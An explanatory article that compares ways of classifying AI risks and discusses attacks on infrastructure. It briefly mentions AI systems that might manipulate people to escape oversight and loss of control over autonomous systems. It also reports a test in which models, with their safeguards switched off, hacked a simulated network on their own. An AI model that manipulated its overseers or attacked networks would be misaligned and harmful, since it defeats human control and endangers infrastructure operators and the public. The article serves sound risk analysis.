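# Grouping AI Risks by Immediacy and Scope: Direct Cyber-Physical Threats and Slower Structural Harms

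## What does it mean to group AI risks by immediacy and scope?

Analysts often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups. The first consists of attacks and accidents that damage computer systems, machinery or people directly and soon, such as the hacking of a power station. The second consists of slower harms to work, human dignity, the balance of power and relations between states. The grouping is based on immediacy, which is roughly how soon and how directly a harm arrives, and scope, which is how far it reaches. Only some risks fit the common assumption that direct harms come early and stay small while indirect ones come late and spread widely.

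### Hazard, harm and risk

A harm is the damage itself, such as a broken leg, a lost income or a town without clean water. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. In its working definitions, a hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For example, connecting a waterworks' control computer to the open internet is a hazard, and the harm is contaminated water. The risk depends on how likely the contamination is and how ill it would make people.

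The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one kind of attack has a one-in-ten chance each year of cutting power to 50,000 homes, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting it to 5 million. Each averages 5,000 homes a year. A government might still worry more about the second, because neighbouring regions can send crews and generators to a small outage, but not if they have lost power too. The average doesn't show that difference, which is one reason to look at scope separately.

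Multiplying probability by severity also requires numbers for both. Regulators can count car crashes per mile driven. A few companies gaining control of a decisive technology might happen once or never, so there is no comparable rate to count, and people disagree about how bad it would be. Estimates of probability and severity for such risks are usually matters of judgement.

### Direct threats and structural harms

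A direct threat is a risk whose harm an investigator could trace to a particular attack or failure through a short chain of causes. For example, an attacker might use an AI model to write a script that breaks into a power company's programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps. The controller then shuts the equipment down, and customers lose power. A driverless car that misreads the road and hits another vehicle is also a direct threat, and its chain of causes is even shorter.

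These two examples differ in intent. Misuse is harm that people cause by using AI with harmful intent. An accident is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way its makers or users did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this pair as the prevailing way to divide AI risks and gave a self-driving car collision as the typical accident.

Both examples also involve a cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical equipment such as a power grid, a vehicle or a water plant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *cyber physical systems* includes human beings as components alongside the digital and physical parts. A second NIST entry, *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists energy supply, traffic management, emergency response and manufacturing among the uses. In such a system, a wrong instruction opens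 a valve or turns a steering wheel with no further human decision. Many direct threats involve cyber-physical systems, but some do not, such as a scam that uses AI-generated images to empty a bank account, or a biological weapon made in a laboratory with a model's advice.

A structural harm arises because AI changes incentives, bargaining power or institutions, rather than from a single attack or failure. Falling demand for junior workers is an example. If a model can draft the documents that trainees used to draft, each employer has a reason to hire fewer trainees, and doing so is neither unlawful nor unusual. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence from before December 2025 and found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of declining demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

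The control of advanced AI by a few firms is another structural harm. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that if AI also brings increasing returns to scale, so that a company becomes more efficient as it grows, big companies pull further ahead. A market can end up with three or four suppliers this way even if every product works as intended.

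### Onset, speed, causal distance and scope

"Immediate" can mean at least three things, and analysts do not always specify which one they have in mind.

- **Onset** is when a harm is expected to begin.
- **Speed** is how fast a harm unfolds once it has begun.
- **Causal distance** is how many steps lie between the AI system and the harm.

A harm can be immediate in one of these senses and remote in another. The loss of entry-level jobs may already have begun, but it would happen over years, through the decisions of thousands of employers. A nuclear war that AI had made more likely might be decades away or never happen, but once it began, it could kill millions within hours.

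Causal distance is the hardest of the three to pin down, because the number of steps depends on how detailed the account is. The attack on the power company has about four steps as described above, but a more detailed account could list ten. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest a more robust test, which is to ask what would happen if one person had behaved differently. If the attacker had not acted, the power would have stayed on, but if one employer had kept hiring trainees, the labour market would barely have changed. In structural cases, they argue, changing any one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk much the same. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set off the slide.

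Scope is how far a harm reaches, from one site or incident to a whole society or the relations between states. It differs from severity, which is how badly the harm hurts those it reaches. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, reproduces a grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that puts the two on separate axes. A fatal car crash has tiny scope but the greatest possible severity for its victim. A leak of a billion email addresses has enormous scope, but most of the people affected would hardly notice.

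Grey and Segerie's own scale combines the two. Its lowest level covers individual and local harms, such as autonomous car crashes and regional power cuts. Next come catastrophic risks, which they define as harm to roughly 10% of the world's population with eventual recovery still possible. The highest level is existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. They class both mass unemployment and a cyberattack that cripples one nation's infrastructure as catastrophic. The cyberattack fits that definition only loosely, since only India and China each have a tenth of the world's people. Even so, the example shows that an attack on a power grid has no fixed scope, because the same kind of break-in can start a regional blackout or a national one.

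### Six risks side by side

The table places six commonly discussed risks on all four measures. These illustrative placements are based on judgement rather than measurement, and a reasonable analyst could place several risks differently.

| Risk | Onset | Speed | Causal distance | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | Preparations now, limited damage so far | Minutes to days | Short | One plant to a whole country |
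| Driverless car crash | Now | Seconds | Very short | A few people |
| AI-aided biological weapon | Uncertain | Weeks to months | Medium | One city to the world |
| Job displacement | Early signs now | Years | Long | A whole society |
| Concentration of power | Disputed | Years to decades | Long | A society to the world |
| Weakened nuclear deterrence | Uncertain | Years of build-up, then possibly hours | Long | Relations between states, and whole populations if war follows |

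The car crash is the easiest row to fill in because its onset, speed, cause and scope are all clear. In May 2026, for example, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Avride's automated driving system after identifying 16 crashes, most of which were consistent with the software making a bad move in traffic. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, a human safety monitor sat in the driver's seat in every case, and one crash caused a minor injury. Avride later recalled 223 vehicles because older software might change lanes without yielding.

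Grid attacks are harder to classify, mostly by onset, because some of the reported activity is still preparation while physical damage has begun on a small scale. In August 2026 US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers of a type common in energy and water plants. The agencies called this an active threat, although the activity they described was reconnaissance and preparation (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). That same month the British press reported that Iran-backed hackers had forced a UK power plant to shut down for four days. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply, and that recent attacks on American water systems had led to changes in water pressure and precautionary advice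 to boil water in some towns.

It is unclear whether AI caused any of that damage. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a security firm that had followed one Iranian group for about nine months found signs that the group was building AI models into its operations. But the firm had not determined whether AI played any part in the recent attacks on European refrigeration systems. It is much harder for an investigator to tell who or what wrote the script used in an attack than to see that a freezer stopped. "Now" is therefore a fair entry for attacks on infrastructure, but a more tentative one for those assisted by AI.

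Some rows don't fit cleanly into either group. An AI-aided biological weapon counts as a direct threat by the test of blame, because particular people would have made and released it. But its scope could match or exceed that of any structural harm in the table, and nobody can say when the harm would begin. Several AI developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Someone with a model's advice would still have to buy materials, do the laboratory work and release the weapon, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to judge how far those material barriers hold people back.

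Weakened nuclear deterrence has the opposite mix, with a structural cause but a harm that would arrive faster than a bioweapon's. Deterrence rests on second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines that would survive a first attack and let a state hit back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could help a rival track those forces by collecting and processing more data. A state that feared losing them would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The cause is structural because no one has misused an AI system and no system has malfunctioned.

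Even the car crash is hard to classify. After an Uber test vehicle killed someone in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim in time for emergency braking. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that an apparent accident can stem from career and market pressure. If that pressure counts as part of the causal chain, the table's entry for the crash would have to be "medium" or "long" instead of "very short".

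### Why sort risks at all?

People sort risks because they cannot work on all of them at once. A ministry with one budget for AI safety has to choose between securing waterworks and retraining junior clerks, and an unsorted list of several hundred dangers does little to help it choose. Grey and Segerie say that sorting by severity helps direct limited resources, while sorting by cause helps find where someone could intervene.

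The group a risk is placed in can determine who works on it and with what tools. Direct threats usually have an obvious person or organisation to deal with them. The police can pursue a hacker, a plant operator can take a controller off the internet, and a carmaker can update its software. It is seldom as clear who should act on structural harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that dealing with these harms requires shared norms and institutions, and social scientists and historians as well as engineers and security specialists. If a structural harm is wrongly grouped with direct threats, it may be assigned to an office set up to catch attackers, which has little reason to study labour markets or submarine detection.

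Many analysts separate direct from structural dangers, but they draw the line in different ways and for different purposes, with no single theory behind the grouping. Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide risks into misuse, accidents and structure. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Grey and Segerie list misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want) and systemic risks, and they describe their scheme as one of many possible. Merging the first two categories in each list gives roughly the same two groups, direct and structural.

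The same term can refer to different groups of risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for those that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, which is close to structural harm. They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. An engineered pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice could count as a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

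## Who groups AI risks this way, and by what rule?

Most published schemes for sorting AI risks group them by what causes the harm, and some by who suffers it. Few use immediacy. The line between direct threats and structural harms tends to appear as a by-product, because a rule about causes separates a hacker from a changing labour market. Because the rules differ, the same event, such as a software failure that launches a missile, can count as a direct threat in one scheme and a structural harm in another.

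### From malicious use to structure

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew an early version of the line between direct threats and structural harms by limiting its scope. It considered only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security, and only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It presented the findings of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

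They sorted these malicious uses by the kind of security under attack:

- **Digital security** covers attacks on computer systems and the people who use them, such as automated hacking or an imitation of a colleague's voice.
- **Physical security** covers attacks with drones and other machines. It also covers attacks that subvert cyber-physical systems, for example by making driverless cars crash.
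- **Political security** covers mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and manipulated videos.

These categories overlap. An intruder who takes over a waterworks' controllers uses digital means to cause physical harm, and the example of the cars suggests that Brundage and colleagues would classify the attack by its physical effect. Political security fits less well with the other categories because it includes something close to a structural harm, even though the scheme is restricted to deliberate attacks. Forging a video is a deliberate act by a particular person, so it counts as malicious use. But Brundage and colleagues also worried that democracies might lose the ability to sustain truthful public debate, and that harm would build up over thousands of forgeries.

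Brundage and colleagues left out threats that might follow from mass unemployment, along with other second- or third-order effects of AI. They also left out dangers that arise between parties with no malicious intent, such as competing developers who might cut corners on safety, or ever-faster autonomous weapons that might cause a conflict to escalate out of control. These exclusions would now count as structural harms. Brundage and colleagues called them "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the document, and didn't claim that they were more distant or less serious.

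A year later, one of the 26 authors, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, addressed some of the excluded topics with Remco Zwetsloot. They objected that people discussing misuse and accidents tend to consider only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then focuses on the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and governments could intervene at many earlier points.

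Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and spread of the First World War. Nobody had misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but they used the example to illustrate this kind of cause and applied the same reasoning to AI and nuclear deterrence.

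Their test for separating the three perspectives is whether changing one agent's behaviour could have prevented the harm. In misuse, that agent is a malicious person whose motives or access to the technology could have been changed. In an accident, it is an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. Structural cases have no such agent, as their avalanche comparison illustrates.

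The test is easier to apply to single incidents than to rates. Without the attacker, a particular power cut would not have happened. But if dozens of criminal groups can use the same AI tools, arresting one of them may barely change the yearly number of attacks. The test would then class the risk of such attacks as structural, even though each attack is misuse. Anyone using the test therefore has to decide whether to apply it to an event or to a level of risk.

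Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about the level of risk and offered structure as a third perspective, alongside misuse and accidents. An analyst could apply more than one perspective to the same event, as they did in treating a fatal Uber crash as both an accident and a product of structure. Later writers have mostly turned the perspectives into separate categories. Google DeepMind's researchers, for instance, list structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

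### Adversarial and structural risks

In 2023, the organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("global catastrophic risks") drew up the scheme that comes closest to a plain two-way grouping, while working on how Spain would implement the European Union's AI Act. Its staff reviewed the literature and asked four outside experts which risks policymakers should keep in mind. They called a risk adversarial if an agent causes it by direct action, whether that agent is a rogue group, a state or a misaligned AI system. They called a risk structural if it has diffuse causes and comes from deploying AI widely or in high-stakes roles.

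The staff started from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three kinds of risk and merged misuse with accidents, because they saw no consistent difference in how the two turn into specific threats. A bank whose customer data is stolen may suffer the same damage whether a criminal directed the AI system or the system was pursuing its own goal. The staff add in a footnote that one could argue nobody can misuse an AI system unless it is prone to allow it, which would mean every misuse also involves a flaw in the system.

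The scheme contains nine risks:

- **Adversarial:** cyberattacks and other unauthorised access; strategic technology development, such as a new biological weapon; and manipulation of users.
- **Structural:** job market disruption; socioeconomic inequality; amplification of bias; epistemic insecurity, which means that people can no longer tell which information is reliable; faulty automation of critical processes; and defective optimisation, in which a system meets a measurable target at the expense of the target's purpose. A hospital that turns away seriously ill patients to improve its performance figures is an example of defective optimisation.

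The staff classed faulty automation as a structural risk, even though their example, an accidental nuclear attack by a fully automated command-and-control system, would happen fast, with few steps between the failure and the harm. Analysts who group accidents with direct threats would count this one as a direct threat too. The staff also merged accidents into the adversarial group, but by "accidents" they meant misalignment, in which an AI system acts as an adversary. They put ordinary errors in the structural group, reasoning that the trouble starts when people hand over critical decisions to machines.

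The staff's historical case does not fit that reasoning very well. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for a missile, and a human supervisor prevented a launch by waiting for more evidence. One person's behaviour made the difference, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the near miss was not structural. A defender of the classification could reasonably reply that the structural question is why a government would remove the supervisor. But that reply shifts attention from the failure to the decision that made it possible, and an analyst could do the same for almost any accident.

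Deepfakes (realistic synthetic video, images or audio) also fit the scheme poorly. They are listed under epistemic insecurity, which makes them structural, although people often make them to deceive. Yet persuading individuals to support a political option counts as adversarial. The staff admitted that the categories were imperfect and said they had prioritized clarity and concreteness over accuracy and completeness.

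They described all nine risks as already present to some extent and likely to grow with AI's capabilities and use, partly because they expected policymakers to underestimate anything that sounded speculative. They did not intend the two groups to separate present dangers from future ones. Another published pair of terms, decisive and accumulative, does describe how a disaster unfolds, but applies only to existential risks.

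### Sorting by how the harm comes about

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into three categories by how the harm arises: through deliberate use, through a failure or unexpected behaviour, or through widespread deployment across society and the economy. Misuse and accidents therefore fall into separate categories.

The malicious-use category covers criminal content (such as scams and fake intimate images), manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunction category covers unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The systemic category has only two sections, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy. Concentration of power and nuclear stability don't have their own sections.

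That gap is weak evidence of how serious Bengio and colleagues think those risks are. They limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement broader work at the United Nations. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The number of entries on each side of the line therefore depends partly on editorial decisions.

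Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories overlap. Manipulation, for example, spans all three mechanisms. They list it under malicious use because criminals and political actors use AI-generated content to change what people believe or do. But the same section describes products that foster psychological dependence because their developers optimised them for engagement, possibly without intending harm. It also mentions a gradual loss of public trust in information, and AI systems that might manipulate people to escape oversight.

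The Chinese standards committee TC260 arrived at a similar societal category by a different rule. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework divided risks into inherent risks, such as flaws in an algorithm, and application risks, which arise when people use AI. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a third category in the second version, "derivative" risks, for broader effects on society. According to China Daily, these include disruption to labour and employment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version covers employment and other social impacts in more depth than the first.

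The Chinese categories start with risks in the technology itself, then cover risks in its uses, and then the consequences of those uses. They roughly sort risks by causal distance from the technology, regardless of intent. A criminal who uses a sound model to write malicious code and a company that carelessly uses one to screen patients would both create application risks.

### Sorting by who suffers, or how many

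Some schemes start with who or what could be harmed instead of with the cause. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) calls a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand" and proposes starting with whoever or whatever is vulnerable. The body, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, argued that this would turn attention from what a risk is to who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable.

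The grouping has four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The first entry under individuals is "human dignity, value or agency", and its examples include manipulation, surveillance, criminal sentencing and AI-assisted targeting. The same heading also covers physical and mental integrity, with driverless cars, medical diagnosis and lethal autonomous weapons as examples, and a person's life opportunities, which include jobs. The economy heading includes both the concentration of power and the stability of critical infrastructure.

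This arrangement puts direct threats and structural harms in the same groups. It counts both being hit by a car and losing a job as harms to individuals, and both a power-grid attack and a monopoly as threats to the economy. This is useful for an official whose job is to protect a particular group. The advisory body used children as an example, recommending privacy protections, child impact assessments and research into how AI affects children's development.

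The arrangement is less useful for choosing a remedy. Someone might be out of work because biased software rejected their application, because a cyberattack bankrupted their employer, or because firms now need fewer trainees. All three cases belong under life opportunities, but the first calls for an audit, the second for better security, and the third for something like retraining.

A newer UN panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, has organised its work by subject. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has separate parts on the economy, on human rights, information and democracy, and on "security, systems and environmental implications", among others. Only the summary orders risks by time, describing current harms before "looking ahead". The current harms include both AI-assisted cyberattacks and a structural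 harm, the gradual erosion of information integrity. Malicious use by novices and the loss of control over autonomous systems appear in the forward-looking part. The panel may still change this scheme, since its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Scope can also serve as the rule. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, interpreted as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. The researchers started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 and drew 13 categories from them. The categories include the economy, democracy and concentrated power, as well as security (which includes cyber warfare) and warfare (which includes nuclear and biological weapons). Both attacks and structural harms qualify if they are large enough. The paper also describes systemic risks as typically cumulative and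 rarely due to a single source. That description fits unemployment much better than a biological attack, so it is narrower than the list.

### Describing each risk on several measures

By 2024 so many schemes existed that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere built a database of them. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted every risk they could find from published classifications. Their journal version (2026) covers 1,725 risks from 74 sources. Some classifications described causes and others described hazards or harms, so the team could not fit everything into one scheme and made two.

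The causal scheme records which entity causes each risk (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome is intentional, and the timing. Timing refers to the stage in the AI system's life, not to how soon the harm arrives. A risk is "pre-deployment" if it occurs before end users have the product and "post-deployment" if it occurs afterwards. A car crash next week and a loss of bargaining power over the next thirty years are both post-deployment. A coding error that leaves a model open to attack is pre-deployment, even if nobody exploits it for years.

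Slattery and colleagues labelled 62% of the 1,612 risks in the March 2025 version of the database as post-deployment and 13% as pre-deployment. The remaining quarter had no clear timing or could occur at either stage. These figures don't measure how many AI risks are near and how many are distant.

They do show how common it still is to think of AI risks as misuse or accidents. The most frequent combination, at 18% of the risks, was an intentional human action after deployment, which is roughly misuse. Unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment, which is roughly an accident, was second at 15%. Together these make up only a third of the database. The cause was neither clearly human nor clearly AI for 20% of the risks, and the intent was unclear for 31%. Many structural harms may be in that remainder, but the labels are not enough to confirm it, because the team recorded each risk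 as the original source presented it, and a source might simply list AI as the cause of unemployment.

The team's second scheme sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It puts cyberattacks under malicious actors and misuse, in the same subdomain as weapons, but attacks on AI systems themselves under privacy and security. Unreliable performance falls under AI safety, failures and limitations, and job loss under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 76% of the source documents and malicious use in 71%, so writers have covered both. But competition between AI developers or states, one of the main routes to structural harm in international relations, accounted for only 1% of the risks.

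Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, labels six risks on seven dimensions but does not sort them into groups. Chin selected risks that could be catastrophic, meaning that they could cause widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The table gives Chin's labels for four of the six.

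| Dimension | Cyber offence | Gradual loss of control | Environmental risk | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: does anyone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency: does the harm come from AI's ability or its failure? | Ability | Ability, or variable | Variable | Variable |
| Entity: do humans or AI systems cause it? | Variable | Variable | Variable | Variable |
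| Polarity: does one agent cause it, or several interacting? | One | Several | Variable | Variable |
| Linearity: is the causal path straightforward, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach: does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Stays | Stays | Spills over | Spills over |
| Order: is it a direct effect or a consequence of one? | First | First, or variable | First | Second |

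Chin classes AI risks by intent, linearity, reach and order, but these four labels don't divide the risks into two clean groups. Cyber offence and geopolitical risk differ on all four, while environmental risk shares some labels with each. Like most structural harms, it is unintentional and spills over to outsiders, but Chin classes it as linear and first-order, the same as a cyberattack.

Some of the labels are open to question. Gradual loss of control has double entries because Chin's discussion and summary table disagree. Chin also marks biological weapons as a risk whose harm stays mainly with those directly involved, although an epidemic would infect people who had no part in its release. The seven dimensions conspicuously omit onset and speed, though Chin acknowledges that other dimensions may be useful.

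Chin treats job loss mostly as a step towards gradual loss of control, in which capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces workers and leaves people without autonomy or the means to meet basic needs. Job loss is not one of the six risks Chin lists, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat labour market disruption as a risk in its own right.

### Where a cyberattack, an accident and job loss land

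The final table applies the main rules to an attack on a power company's computers, a driverless car crash caused by a software error, and the loss of junior office jobs. Some placements are inferences, because not every scheme covers every case. For example, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales has no entry for car crashes, and faulty automation is the nearest fit. The cyberattack's place in the Chinese framework is based on Chin's summary of the first version, which lists cyberspace risks among application risks.

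Most schemes that cover both the cyberattack and job loss put them in separate categories. Several schemes give the accident its own category, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales groups it with job loss, and none firmly groups it with the cyberattack.

| Scheme | Sorting rule | Groups | Cyberattack | Accident | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Kind of security under attack | 3 | Digital or physical security | Left out | Left out |
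| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Whether changing one agent's behaviour would lower the risk | 3 | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, 2023 | Direct action by an agent, or diffuse effects of deployment | 2 | Adversarial | Structural | Structural |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024 | Who or what is vulnerable | 4 | Economy, or politics and society | Individuals | Individuals, or economy |
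| Slattery and colleagues, 2024 (domains) | Type of hazard or harm | 7 | Malicious actors and misuse | AI safety, failures and limitations | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Distance from the technology | 3 | Application | Inherent or application | Derivative |
| Chin, 2025 | Labels on seven dimensions | None (6 risks) | Cyber offence | No entry | A step in gradual loss of control |
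| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Mechanism of harm | 3 | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

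## How do attacks and accidents involving AI cause direct harm?

AI can cause direct harm when people use it to carry out an attack, when they attack an AI system that others depend on, or when an AI system fails during ordinary use. At a waterworks, for example, criminals might use a model to help them break into the control computers. They might instead tamper with the readings sent to a model that monitors water quality, so that it fails to detect contamination. Even without an attack, the model might fail to detect contamination if the plant has changed its treatment process since engineers trained the model.

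The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this division in its April 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* traces it to risk assessments by the agencies responsible for 16 sectors. The agencies thought attackers could use AI to extend their existing methods, and reported that their sectors had mostly adopted AI for tasks that were already partly automated. The DHS definition of attacks using AI, which SecurityWeek reproduces, covers physical attacks as well as computer break-ins. It would therefore include sabotage planned with a model's help, even if the attack itself involved no computers.

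The DHS division doesn't quite match the usual one between misuse and accidents. Using AI to attack someone is misuse, and a failure in ordinary work is an accident. An attack on an AI system has features of both, since a person means harm but the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. The attacker may not even use AI. The DHS division is still practical for a waterworks, because the company has little say over which models criminals use but chooses which ones to install in its own plant.

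### From an office network to a physical process

Breaking into a company's computers is usually only the first step in an attack on its machinery. Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue Model, which arranges computers and devices in levels by how close they are to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI might fit into operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries.

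From the office down to the machinery, the levels are:

- **Levels 4 and 5:** the business networks, where staff handle things like email and billing.
- **Level 3:** systems that supervise a whole site and keep its operating records.
- **Level 2:** the screens and software through which operators watch and manage one process.
- **Level 1:** the controllers that regulate equipment automatically.
- **Level 0:** the sensors, valves and motors themselves.

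An intruder who gets into a chemical plant's office network could steal staff records or lock the company out of its files. To operate the plant's valves, they would also have to get into the control network, which many operators keep separate, and learn what its equipment does. That equipment may be old, specialised and different from one plant to the next. CISA and its partners describe network diagrams, schematics and similar engineering data as highly valuable to attackers. They warn that pooling a plant's sensor data for AI models creates another risk, because attackers could use the data to do more targeted damage.

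A plant's safety devices can limit the damage done by an intruder who controls a pump. For example, a relief valve opens mechanically when the pressure passes a set point, regardless of the control computer's instructions. A separate safety system may also shut down the whole process. These devices can often prevent an explosion, but a shutdown is still expensive, and if the plant supplies water or power, its customers may lose service.

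An attack on a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange can cause harm in fewer steps. The money is itself a set of computer records, so an intruder only has to change the records.

### What happens when one stage becomes easier

The later stages of an attack can greatly reduce the chance of physical damage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a plant's office network. If they get in, they have a 20% chance of reaching the control equipment. If they reach it, they have a 10% chance of causing physical damage despite the safety devices. They have to succeed at every stage, so the chance of damage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

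Now suppose a new AI model makes it certain that the attacker will get into the office network. The chance of damage rises to 1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. It only doubles because the attacker already had a 50% chance of getting in. The table shows what happens if other stages become easier. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Enter office network | Reach control equipment | Cause damage despite safety devices | Chance of damage |
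|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Entering the office network becomes certain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Reaching the control equipment becomes certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Safety devices always fail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 10% |
| Every stage becomes twice as likely | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% |

An attacker gains most from help with the hardest stage. Halving the attacker's chance of success at any one stage halves the overall chance, so it makes sense for the defender to start with the stage where that is easiest.

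The last row shows why the 2% figure could be too reassuring. A model that is good at breaking into office networks may also be good at reaching the controllers and working out what they do, in which case the improvements multiply.

Attackers might also launch more attacks if each one costs less. If each attack has a 1% chance of causing damage, attacks on 100 unrelated plants have a 63% chance of damaging at least one of them. At 2% each, the chance is 87%. These figures don't apply to 100 attacks on the same plant, because a relief valve that stops one may well stop them all.

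### Attacks carried out with AI

The best recent evidence on attacks with AI is about breaking into company networks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest "cyber range", or simulated network for testing attacks. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

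Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute's staff spent five months designing, building and securing the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted weakness for the models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

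| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve straight successes don't prove that the model would always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be very high against a network that follows many of the recommended security practices. In April 2026, the institute had reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

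The conditions of the test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and said the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against a particular company.

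The lack of a security team could make a large difference, because an attack that takes hours gives defenders time to notice it. If a team had a one-in-ten chance each hour of spotting an intruder and shutting them out, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would go unnoticed about 20% of the time. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, that would fall to about 1%. An attack as short as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would go unnoticed 57% of the time. Two models that always succeed in an undefended network could therefore have very different success rates against defenders, although real detection rates aren't constant and an attacker who expected defenders might behave differently.

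If $168 were the typical cost of an attempt, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford. But they would also need a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which they might not be able to get.

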